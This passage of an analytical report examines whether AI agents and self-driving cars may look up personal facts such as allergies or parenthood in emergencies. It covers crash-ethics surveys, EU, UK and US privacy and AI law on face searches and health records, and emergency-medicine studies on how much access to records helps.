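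The commission relied on a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. It said a program that reduces the number of injuries might be different, because nobody knows who will be hit when engineers write it. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, even the eventual victim had a reason to want it beforehand. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

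A rule that favours parents fails this test. Most adults know whether they have children, so those without children can see in advance that the rule puts them at greater risk. A rule that favours the young does better, because everybody benefits from it in childhood and is at greater risk from it later. The commission bans that rule as well, so its position must rest on more than equal risk. The commission appeals to the idea that each individual is "sacrosanct". It could not agree on whether a car may choose the fewest deaths when several people are already in danger, and it recommended further study.

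Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics, takes a stricter view. Bendel began asking in 2012 whether a car that can't avoid an accident should count its possible victims, or classify them by gender, age, ethnicity or importance. Bendel concluded that the car should do neither when the possible victims are human. This account comes from *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, a paper by Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, including Bendel, that mainly tests how language models answer such dilemmas. Refusing to count is much harder to defend than refusing to classify, since a car that ignores numbers might hit five people instead of one.

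Refusing to classify people can also lead to more deaths. A given impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a healthy 30-year-old, so a car that had to hit one of them would cause fewer deaths on average by hitting the younger adult. This choice doesn't require judging whose life is worth more, but Rule 9 forbids it because it distinguishes people by age or physical constitution.

Lin describes a similar case with two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, but it would penalise a sensible precaution and might encourage other riders to stop wearing helmets. Lin compares a program that makes such choices to a targeting algorithm, because it systematically directs collisions at one kind of road user.

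If a car hits someone because a database shows they have no children, it has selected them for a personal characteristic, whereas being hit for standing closer is bad luck. A critic might point out that the victim dies either way, but the rule also affects people who are never hit. Everyone without children would have to cross the road knowing that the cars around them were programmed to rank their lives lower.

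Choosing at random avoids this and needs no personal facts. But it ignores differences that matter, so it makes most sense after a hospital has used the relevant medical facts. If two unconscious patients need the same operating theatre, an agent can search their records for anything that shows who needs surgery sooner or is more likely to survive it. If the patients are still equal after that, a draw is faster than looking up whether they have children, and neither family has to hear that the other patient was worth more.

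### The Moral Machine and its critics

The largest survey of these choices comes from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website, which opened in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car that had to kill one of two groups, and asked what the car should do. Each group usually contained between one and five characters. The scenarios varied nine things:

- the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status
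- whether pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions.

Several features changed at once in each scenario, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature affects people's choices. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and young people over old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for elderly ones, so respondents spared the younger side about three times in four. They also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly.

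The four characters that participants spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The study did not test parenthood, so it does not directly measure how much weight people would give to whether someone has children.

The answers varied by region, and Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by preference. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for people of higher status followed the same pattern and was also stronger in countries with more economic inequality. If manufacturers followed local opinion, poor pedestrians would be at greater risk in the most unequal countries.

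The respondents had chosen to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The scenarios also treated everybody's age and status, and the outcome of each option, as certain.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a feature should be ignored. They surveyed 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which of two groups cars should save at the expense of the other, for example women or men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% favored women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

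The sample can't explain the difference, because the people who faced a forced choice gave answers close to those in the Moral Machine. The two questions measure different things. In a forced choice, even someone who thinks that sex should carry no weight has to choose, and the slightest leaning is enough to decide the answer. If almost everyone leans slightly towards saving women, the result looks like a strong demand for cars that do so.

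In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's designers argued that respondents could have ignored age by basing their choices on the other differences between the groups. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no effect of age. The designers also criticised Bigman and Gray's wording because only the two unequal options mentioned killing. They wrote that it would have been just as accurate to say that the car would "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people.

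Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study, where the equal option was worded to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even so, 92.6% of respondents chose it for gender and 84.7% for status. But on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

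The Moral Machine's designers also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each feature, where the midpoint meant that the feature should not count. The midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness and status, although users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas themselves. For age, most users still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced the final settings, though more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

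Both teams found that most people, when given the option, don't want cars to rank victims by sex, fitness or status, but their results on age differ.

### Surveys about parents and intensive care

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 people in Britain to imagine being a doctor with two patients and one ventilator. Respondents could choose a patient or toss a coin. They were willing to give priority to patients with young children and to healthcare workers.

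When the patients differed only in age, with the same chance of survival and life expectancy, between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger one. This suggests they cared about more than how many years of life would be saved. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65% chose to flip a coin.

People therefore don't always choose equal treatment when it is offered. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat young and old alike, while most of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents rejected the coin toss unless the two patients were almost the same age. The difference might come from the wording, since tossing a coin sounds more careless than treating people equally. People may also trust a doctor more than a machine to make this choice, or see a difference between giving someone a ventilator and running someone over. The surveys differed in all these ways, so comparing them can't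 show which one mattered.

Street, Street and Flynn (2021), in *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, measured how strongly people favour parents. They asked 306 Australians to choose which of two patients should get a bed, varying the patients' age, occupation, caring responsibilities, previous health and chance of survival. Their simplest statistical model implies that respondents would choose a patient with a child aged 5 to 12 over an otherwise identical patient with no dependants about 72% of the time. The figure for a patient caring for a dependent adult is about 63%, so respondents valued care for others as well as parenthood.

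The same estimates imply that respondents would choose the parent about 61% of the time even if the parent had a 25% chance of survival and the other patient 50%. A hospital that followed this preference would save fewer patients. The survey was designed to compare public opinion with professional guidance, which is more cautious. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society says that giving priority to adults with caring responsibilities may be justifiable, but only between patients whose medical prospects are equal.

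These averages don't show the disagreement among respondents. A more detailed model, which fitted the answers better, divided the respondents into three groups. About a third chose almost at random. The other two groups put more weight on the chance of survival or on age, and Street and colleagues describe their preference for carers as slight.

*The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* reports another experiment on intensive care, with 1,461 people from a representative panel. The experiment also forced respondents to choose, which the paper presents as an advantage because it keeps egalitarian values from influencing the answers. Forced choices are useful for measuring trade-offs, but they leave out the option of treating everyone equally, which is the most important answer for deciding whether an agent should rank people at all.

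### What a survey can show about an agent

A survey can show which rules people are likely to accept. Awad and colleagues argue that this matters even if the public is wrong, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate self-driving cars whose rules offend them. They expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, and a government that adopts Rule 9 would have to be ready to explain the rule.

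But popularity doesn't make a rule fair. In the British survey, 74% of respondents gave the ventilator to a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white victims. The results might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it.

The type of question also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that a relative would need a ventilator later in the year, and to choose a policy without knowing whether the relative's chance of survival would be high or low. Ninety percent supported treating the patient with the better chance. The question is close to the German commission's test, because both concern what people would accept before they know whether they will gain or lose. Asking the same question about parenthood would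 be harder, since most respondents already know which of their relatives have children.

All of these surveys also supplied the facts, which were always correct. Nobody in the scenarios had to search for a face, open a record or wait for an answer. Someone who would give the last bed to a mother has not agreed that cameras should identify pedestrians so that cars can spare mothers. If a health service decided, after public debate, to favour carers when patients are otherwise equal, its staff could ask about caring responsibilities at admission. An agent would need to search for the answer only when nobody could give it.

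## What privacy and AI law allows in an emergency

A lookup can break the law even if it would help someone. It involves up to three acts, and each needs its own permission: an agent runs a face search, a record-holder such as a hospital releases a record, and someone acts on what the record contains. For example, a hospital may be allowed to tell an ambulance crew about a named patient's allergies even if the crew had no right to find the name through a face search.

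### Vital interests in EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Article 6(1) lists six. Point (d) covers uses necessary to protect the vital interests of the person concerned or of someone else, which in practice means matters of life and death.

Health data need a second permission, because Article 9 prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The prohibition also covers biometric data used to identify someone, including the numerical template that software computes from a face. Point (c) of *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* makes an exception for vital interests, but only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent".

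An unconscious patient meets that condition. Thomas Helbing's *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, gives a similar typical example of an emergency patient whose illnesses, medication and allergies the hospital has to know. Helbing adds that vital interests usually can't override a refusal by someone who is able to decide. An agent therefore usually can't open a conscious patient's file against their will just because it calculates that they would benefit.

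Hospitals rarely need to rely on the vital interests exception to read their own patients' files, because another exception in Article 9 allows the use of health data for diagnosis and treatment under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. An agent that fetches an allergy entry for a hospital doctor fits this exception well. A passer-by's personal agent would have to rely on vital interests instead, and the hospital would still have to decide whether to answer it.

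Matching the patient's face against a gallery is harder to justify than opening the file, because the search also uses the biometric data of everyone in the gallery. Most of those people are able to give or refuse consent, so the vital interests exception, read literally, covers the patient but not them. A hospital could avoid the problem by asking patients at registration for explicit consent to join a gallery for emergencies. The search would then find only people who had agreed to it. The law is unsettled on whether a hospital could run the search without that consent.

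In the collision, a carmaker might argue that it searches one pedestrian's face to protect the other's life. But the pedestrians are conscious and can't consent only because the car has no time to ask, so a court would have to decide whether they are "physically incapable" of consenting. Even if they are, the search must be necessary to protect life. The car will hit one of them whether or not it knows their names, so the lookup can change who dies but doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

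The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has read that exemption narrowly. In 2014 it held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. The case for exempting a passer-by whose agent searches a stranger's face on a company's servers would be even weaker, and the company would have its own duties in any case.

### Purpose, minimisation and automated decisions

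Whatever the legal ground, Article 5 of the GDPR requires purpose limitation: an organisation may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected them. A hospital records allergies to help its staff avoid dangerous drugs, so an emergency search serves the original purpose. A tax office records people's children to calculate the parents' tax, which has nothing to do with choosing whom a car should hit. Article 5 also requires data minimisation, so an agent searching the hospital's records should open only the allergy entry.

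These general rules matter because the GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't separate treatment facts from ranking facts. An allergy gets special protection as health data, but the number of someone's children does not. The list reflects how private a fact usually is, and the harm a particular use could do matters only under the purpose and necessity tests.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision uses health or biometric data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Protecting someone's vital interests is not an exception. An agent may therefore find the unconscious patient's allergy record, but it generally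 may not choose the antibiotic without a doctor.

Putting a doctor nominally in charge may not prevent an agent's output from counting as the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By analogy, an agent that displays only "do not give penicillin" might be making the decision if doctors always follow it. If the agent instead reports the allergy, the date of the entry and how it matched the file to the patient, the doctor can judge whether to rely on the record.

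None of the exceptions seems to fit the two pedestrians, who have no contract with the carmaker and have not agreed to anything. A critic could object that the same argument would apply to ordinary emergency steering, which also uses images of people and can determine who gets hurt. A carmaker could reply that avoiding an obstacle is not a decision about anyone in particular, but that reply is much weaker once the car looks up facts about the individuals in front of it. European courts have applied Article 22 to credit scores and to drivers who work through apps, but whether it applies to collisions remains open.

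These articles may change. On 21 October, national governments agreed on a position on simplifying data protection law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current text applies for now.

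### Hidden entries in European health records

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in 2025, will let health professionals open patients' records from anywhere in the EU. It also gives patients the right to hide all or part of their record, and hospital staff will not be able to see that anything is hidden. An empty allergy field could therefore mean either that no allergy was recorded or that the patient hid the entry.

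Article 11(5) allows a hospital to open hidden data when this is necessary to protect the patient's vital interests. The system must log each such access in a form the patient can easily read. The override protects only the person whose record is opened, whereas the GDPR's vital interests ground also covers other people. A hospital therefore couldn't use the override to open one patient's hidden entries to help another patient who needs the same bed.

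Countries may also let people opt out of the shared system altogether, and may bar anyone outside the original hospital from seeing their data, even to save the patient's life. The regulation allows people this control over their records even though some will be worse off in an emergency as a result. An agent must therefore never treat a missing record as evidence that a patient has no allergies.

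Only health professionals with recognised electronic identification will be able to use the access service, so an agent would have to work through a doctor's or nurse's access. The regulation doesn't make clear whether a hospital could leave that access open for an agent that starts searches on its own. The system also can't guarantee that it will find the right person. The regulation's preamble says that matching identities across borders may be difficult and suggests giving foreign patients a code or token, which would help an unconscious visitor only if someone found it.

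The access rules take effect on 26 March 2029 for prescriptions and for patient summaries, which include allergies, and two years later for test results, scans and discharge reports. Until then, emergency access depends mainly on each country's own law.

### Face searches under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that affect face searches, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban applies only when every part of that description is met. The system must identify people by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement and without significant delay, in a place open to the public. The police, or someone acting for them, must also be using it to deal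 with crime or threats to public security.

Unlocking a phone with a face is therefore outside the ban, and so is a search run long after the event. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that a delay is generally significant if the person has probably left the place by the time the search runs. The ban does cover police who put mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people, an example given in *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Dubai's driverless patrol vehicle would face the same ban on a European street.

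There are three exceptions, which apply only in countries that have passed laws to permit them:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Under the exception for threats to life, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are already looking for, unless the threat is terrorism. This lets them search a crowd for a known person's face, but not use a stranger's face to find their name in a medical emergency or an imminent crash.

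The procedure would also take too long for a collision. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. If that is impossible, they may begin without it but must apply within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm any match before anyone acts on it.

A hospital or carmaker acting for itself is outside this ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such organisations must follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The GDPR still governs biometric data outside law enforcement, under a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The same would probably be true if a hospital asked the police to help identify a patient in a coma, since nobody would be investigating a crime. But national governments can tighten the rules. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, points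 out that they could extend the ban to private companies.

The other ban, in Article 5(1)(e), does apply to hospitals and companies. It prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. This rules out the most obvious way to build a database that could identify almost any stranger.

European privacy regulators had already acted against such databases under the GDPR. Between 2022 and 2024, several imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that had built one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Dutch regulator rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime gave the company a valid legal ground. A carmaker trying to save lives would have a more sympathetic aim, but it would need just as many faces from people who had never agreed. If it built the database from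 its own cars' footage, a court would have to decide whether that footage counts as CCTV.

Authorities could penalize violations of these bans from August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under them. The bans' exact limits therefore depend on the wording of the Act and the European Commission's guidelines.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. It adds bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of real people, and leaves the two bans on face searches unchanged. It also confirms that the AI Act doesn't displace the GDPR, so a hospital has to comply with both.

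The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Remote face searches and emergency triage software are on the high-risk list, and from 2 December 2027 they will need risk management, activity logs and human oversight. Most of these requirements will not apply directly to driving software, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval system.

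### Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes

Since July 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

A car may not favor a pedestrian for being young or having children, whether that information comes from a database or the car's camera.

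The rule restricts how a car may weigh lives, but the car may still detect differences between people. It may recognise that a pedestrian is using a wheelchair and allow more time for the crossing, because wheelchair use is a treatment fact. It may not count the wheelchair as a reason to hit or spare that person. Neither the statute nor the Ethics Commission's report expressly settles whether a car may endanger one person to spare five.

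Section 1e also undermines the legal case for the earlier steps of a lookup. If the car may not use family status to choose, there is no lawful purpose for retrieving it, so the search fails the GDPR's necessity test even if it is instant.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority enforces the rule mainly by checking a vehicle's design before approving it, so a violation could be found without a crash. The rule doesn't cover driver assistance in ordinary cars. The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar prohibition, so a manufacturer can't easily avoid the ban by seeking approval in another member state.

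### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it, but the vital interests ground and the separate condition for health data remain. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms in its guidance *Vital interests* that the health data condition applies only if the person can't consent. The ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?* adds that an organisation relying on vital interests, such as an ambulance service, doesn't need to meet a further condition from the UK's Data Protection Act or prepare a special policy document before it acts.

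The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created another ground, for responding to an emergency. An organisation that uses it doesn't have to weigh its own interests against those of the person concerned. The Act uses the definition of an emergency in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers war, terrorism, and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment on at least a regional scale. A major flood could qualify, but one unconscious patient with a severe infection would not.

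Public authorities can't use the new ground for their official tasks, so a National Health Service hospital can't rely on it when treating a patient. A private company helping during a flood could use it, but would need a separate condition for any health data. The older grounds are therefore still the important ones for a single patient.

Another change in the 2025 Act is more useful for individual emergencies. An organisation that holds personal information for one purpose may now treat saving a life as a compatible new purpose. The ICO's *Vital interests compatibility condition* gives the example of an employee who is unconscious after an accident at work. The employer already knows about the employee's allergies, because it uses that information to make workplace adjustments, and it can tell the ambulance crew about them. This kind of lookup needs no face search and little record linkage,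 because colleagues know who the person is. The ICO still requires the organisation to show that it couldn't protect the person in any other way.

The 2025 Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions, but kept strict conditions for significant ones that use health or biometric data. A hospital agent still can't normally choose a treatment alone. For other significant decisions, organisations must tell the people affected, let them contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards can help someone who was refused a loan, but they can't undo a pedestrian's injuries.

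The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026) warns that agents may seek out new personal information without people's knowledge, reuse data for new purposes, or infer sensitive facts. An agent told broadly to help an unconscious patient might search the patient's social media and infer a pregnancy or a drug habit. The organisation that deploys the agent remains responsible for all of this, even if nobody planned it. The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day.

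The ICO suggests, as one safeguard, that the agent ask a human before it opens personal information. This would work in an emergency department, where a doctor is usually within reach, but it could slow the response to a disaster with dozens of casualties. The ICO also mentions choosing in advance which databases an agent can use. A hospital could apply that idea to individual fields, and let its agent read allergies and current medicines immediately but nothing else without permission.

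British law has no equivalent of Germany's section 1e. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but doesn't specify whom a vehicle should spare. The main barrier to ranking pedestrians is therefore data protection law, where the carmaker's vital-interests argument has the same weaknesses as in the EU. That barrier would be lower if a car ranked people only by what its camera could see, without identifying anyone.

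### United States

American law depends much more on who holds the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle medical records for them. It doesn't bind passers-by, carmakers, social networks or most data brokers. HIPAA also doesn't cover a company that makes personal agents unless the company handles records for an organisation the law covers.

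HIPAA lets one hospital send records to another for treatment without the patient's permission, whether or not there is an emergency, so an unconscious patient's records can be shared. HIPAA limits many other disclosures to the minimum necessary, but that limit doesn't apply when a provider requests or receives records for treatment. A hospital may therefore send the whole file, whereas European law would push it towards sending only the relevant entries. Federal law is stricter about records from addiction treatment programmes, but it also lets medical staff see them without consent in a genuine medical emergency, provided the programme documents the disclosure.

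HIPAA permits these disclosures but generally doesn't require them, so a hospital may refuse if it can't tell who is asking. It must verify the identity and authority of any requester it doesn't know. An agent working for another hospital can show credentials that the record-holder recognises, but a bystander's agent would struggle to prove its identity or authority. The check covers only the requester, so a hospital can correctly verify a doctor and still send the wrong patient's file.

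Under a separate rule, a hospital may disclose information to someone who can reduce a serious and imminent threat to anyone's health or safety, if it believes in good faith that the disclosure is necessary. For example, it might tell a bystander on the phone that the man who has collapsed is diabetic. HIPAA presumes good faith if the hospital relied on a credible statement from a person with apparent knowledge or authority. Whether a statement from an AI agent would count is untested, and a cautious hospital might insist on speaking to the agent's owner.

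This rule would not help in the collision. Disclosing the pedestrians' records would move the danger from one person to the other without reducing it, so a hospital would have trouble justifying the disclosure as necessary. But a car looking up who had children would be unlikely to query a hospital. It could query a data broker or a social network, and HIPAA wouldn't prevent either from providing the information. The American rules therefore protect the source of most treatment facts much better than the sources of ranking facts.

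No general federal law governs face searches by private companies, so the rules depend on the state. One of the strictest state laws, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies and individuals to inform a person in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of that person's face geometry. The Act has no general exception for emergencies.

The Act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so a hospital in Chicago could probably scan an unconscious patient's face without breaking it. The exclusion would not protect a bystander whose agent ran the same scan on the pavement ten minutes earlier, when there may have been nobody else who knew who the patient was. The bystander couldn't get a signed release either, because the patient was unconscious.

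People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. A company that negligently scanned 100,000 pedestrians with its fleet of cars could still owe $100 million, even if none of the cars hit anyone.

If a car used family status to choose a victim, the case would probably reach court as a negligence or product defect claim. The victim's family could argue that a reasonable manufacturer would not have built such a feature. The manufacturer might reply that someone was going to die anyway, and a jury would have to decide whether that was an adequate defence.

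### Answers for the two cases

In the table, "untested" means no court is known to have decided the point. The answers for the patient apply if a hospital runs the agent, and those for the collision apply if a carmaker does.

| Case and place | May the agent search a face? | May the holder release the record? | May someone act on the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, EU | Perhaps, if people in the gallery consented (untested) | Yes, for treatment | Yes, if a clinician really decides |
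| Patient, UK | Perhaps, if people in the gallery consented (untested) | Yes, for treatment | Yes, if a clinician really decides |
| Patient, US | Probably, even in Illinois (untested for agents) | Yes, to a verified provider | Yes |
| Collision, EU | Almost certainly not (untested) | Almost certainly not (untested) | No; Germany forbids it expressly (untested) |
| Collision, UK | Almost certainly not (untested) | Almost certainly not (untested) | No specific ban, but probably unlawful if it relies on a lookup (untested) |
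| Collision, US | Not in Illinois without written consent; varies elsewhere | Medical records: almost certainly not (untested). Brokers' data: HIPAA does not apply | No specific federal ban; possible liability (untested) |

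## What emergency medicine shows about the benefit of having records

The best available evidence on how much a lookup helps comes from emergency medicine, although clinicians, not AI agents, did the lookups. For more than twenty years, researchers have compared emergency patients whose doctors could see records from elsewhere with patients whose doctors could not. An agent might find the same records faster, or find some that nobody thought to look for, but the facts in them would be no more useful to an agent than to a doctor.

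### How often doctors lack something they need

In the summer of 2002, a researcher at a teaching hospital in Ottawa asked emergency doctors, just after they had examined each patient, whether they needed any information that somebody had already collected but that they couldn't get. The doctors said yes for 323 of 1,002 visits, or 32%, and rated almost half of these gaps as very important or essential. They most often wanted the patient's medical history or laboratory results.

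Doctors more often lacked information about sicker patients. Information was missing for about half of the patients in beds with monitoring equipment, and gaps were also more common among older people and those with serious chronic illnesses. Among patients who went home, those with a gap stayed 1.2 hours longer than comparable patients without one. The doctors could only report missing information that they knew or suspected existed, so the survey missed any allergy or operation that nobody had thought to ask about. Some of the missing information may also have arrived later in the visit.

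*Missing medical data in neurological emergency care compromise patient safety* (Krey et al.) reports a similar problem in Germany. Of 272 patients arriving at a neurological emergency department, 27% came with incomplete medical data. Staff had to telephone someone for information about 57% of those patients, compared with 22% of the others.

### Patients who arrive without a name

Very few of these patients can have been unidentified. *Prehospital Facial Recognition Technology* (Misra, Cabeceiras et al., 2026) cites estimates that unidentified patients make up 0.14% to 0.54% of emergency visits in North America. If the Ottawa figure is typical, missing information is roughly 60 to 230 times as common as a missing name. So for most patients, a lookup has to find and open the right record, and a face search would add nothing.

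The rate may be even lower elsewhere. *The problem of unconscious and unidentified patients in emergency department admissions* (Acar and Tekin, 2024) counted 1,324 such patients among about 1.8 million visits to an emergency department in Konya, Türkiye. The count included only people who came by ambulance with reduced or altered consciousness.

Unidentified patients are often in serious danger. *What happens to John Doe?* (2020) describes 114 who came to emergency departments in Saskatoon, Canada, in one year. Triage staff put 86% of them in the two most urgent categories, compared with 19% of all emergency patients. About a third needed hospital admission, and 13% died within three months. Being unidentified may not have contributed to these deaths, since many had severe injuries or had taken drugs. In Konya, 2.9% of unidentified patients died in the emergency department. Acar and Tekin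 judged this rate to be no higher than that found in earlier research on identified patients with altered consciousness.

Hospitals keep poor records of how long identification takes. Sousa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Unidentified women in emergency services*, studied a trauma hospital in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, that had 2,425 visits by unidentified patients in four years. In a sample of 58 women, the median time unidentified was zero days and the longest was 16 days. But 36 of the women left or died without the hospital confirming who they were. Thirteen of those 36 had given a name but had no document to prove it, so a doctor could presumably have asked them about allergies.

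*Unidentified but Not Unknown* (Mahajan, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) audited a trauma centre in Birmingham, England, which gives unidentified patients temporary names based on the radio alphabet. The centre used these names for 20 patients between June and August 2025. Staff later matched 15 of them to a verified identity, but rarely recorded when they did so. One patient received the wrong drug because staff confused two of the temporary names. Quick identification could have prevented that error even if the patient's medical history had been blank.

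In Saskatoon, 26% of these patients eventually said who they were, which was the most common way they were identified. The police identified 15% and relatives 8%, while only 5% were identified from official documents. The last figure is low partly because a patient who arrives with a driving licence is rarely registered as unidentified.

Even a perfect face search might find little of medical use for many of these people, because those who most need identifying tend to have the sparsest records. Eighteen of the 20 Birmingham patients had no previous contact with the hospital, so it would have had no records of them. Their median age was 34. In Saskatoon, 82% were 44 or younger, and in Konya about four in five were foreign nationals, mostly immigrants, whose earlier records may be in another country. In Ottawa, by contrast, doctors most often lacked information about patients who were old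 and chronically ill. A search could still help some young patients, such as a man with epilepsy or diabetes.

### Paramedics with a face recognition app

Misra and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of the unconscious patient. In 2022, paramedics in Miami each visited a simulated home where an actor played a confused elderly patient with a severe infection that began in the urinary tract. The patient was allergic to penicillin and could not give their name. Every paramedic carried a tablet with a face recognition app, and the researchers randomly chose whether the app contained the patient's photograph and medical details.

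| Outcome | App could find the patient (48 paramedics) | App could not (42 paramedics) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported identifying the patient | 40 (83%) | 9 (21%) |
| Reported finding important medical information | 30 (63%) | 4 (10%) |
| Chose the patient's usual hospital | 27 (56%) | 10 (24%) |

Treatment did not differ significantly between the groups. Paramedics in both followed the same protocol for severe infection, which called for fluids, a blood sugar check and, if necessary, drugs to raise blood pressure. The protocol did not include antibiotics, so learning about the penicillin allergy could not change what they did. The allergy would matter to a hospital doctor an hour later, and to the growing number of ambulance crews that give antibiotics themselves.

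The experiment probably overstates how often such an app would help on a real street, because everyone in the first group was already enrolled. The identification figures are also imprecise because they rely on the paramedics' own reports. Nine paramedics reported identifying a patient whom their app could not have matched. Finding a fact also didn't guarantee that paramedics would use it. The app listed the patient's preferred hospital, but 21 of the 48 paramedics who could have looked it up did not choose that hospital.

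### What changes when doctors can see outside records

Most research on real patients concerns health information exchanges, which let separate hospitals and clinics share records electronically. *A randomized, controlled trial of clinical information shared from another institution* (Overhage, Dexter and colleagues, 2002) tested an early version at two urban emergency departments. For a random selection of patients, doctors received a printed summary of another hospital's records and could read the full version online. Charges fell by about $26 per visit at one department, under certain assumptions, and did not change at the other. Admissions and repeat visits did not differ at either department.

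This trial was a pilot and may have missed small benefits. The doctors complained about having to remember passwords and spend time searching. An agent could remove both obstacles, so the results may understate the potential benefit of automatic lookup.

The evidence for fewer repeated tests is stronger, though it comes mostly from studies without random assignment. *Outcomes From Health Information Exchange* (Hersh, Totten and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 34 studies. All four that counted laboratory tests in emergency departments found a reduction, as did all seven that counted scans and X-rays. One large study covered patients in California and Florida who visited emergency departments at two unaffiliated hospitals. If the hospitals shared records, a repeat CT scan was 59% less likely, a repeat ultrasound 44% less likely and a repeat chest X-ray 67% less likely, according to Social Work Today.

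The yearbook review *Health Information Exchange* summarises a newer study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues that found no reduction in repeat imaging. A reduction is a benefit only if the patient didn't need the second test. None of the research that Hersh and colleagues reviewed checked whether skipping a test had been appropriate in individual cases.

Results for hospital admissions are mixed. Five of the eight studies in the 2015 review found fewer admissions and three found no reduction. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that hospitals in an exchange had fewer admissions among people recently sent home from an emergency department, but more among people who had recently left a hospital ward. One reason may be that doctors draw different conclusions from the same record. In *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients*, Noriega, Nañez and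 colleagues (2025) had pairs of trainee doctors in El Paso review 55 real cases of patients who had visited another hospital's emergency department within the previous three days. In 53% of cases, after reading the earlier record, the two doctors gave different answers about whether it would affect their decision to admit the patient.

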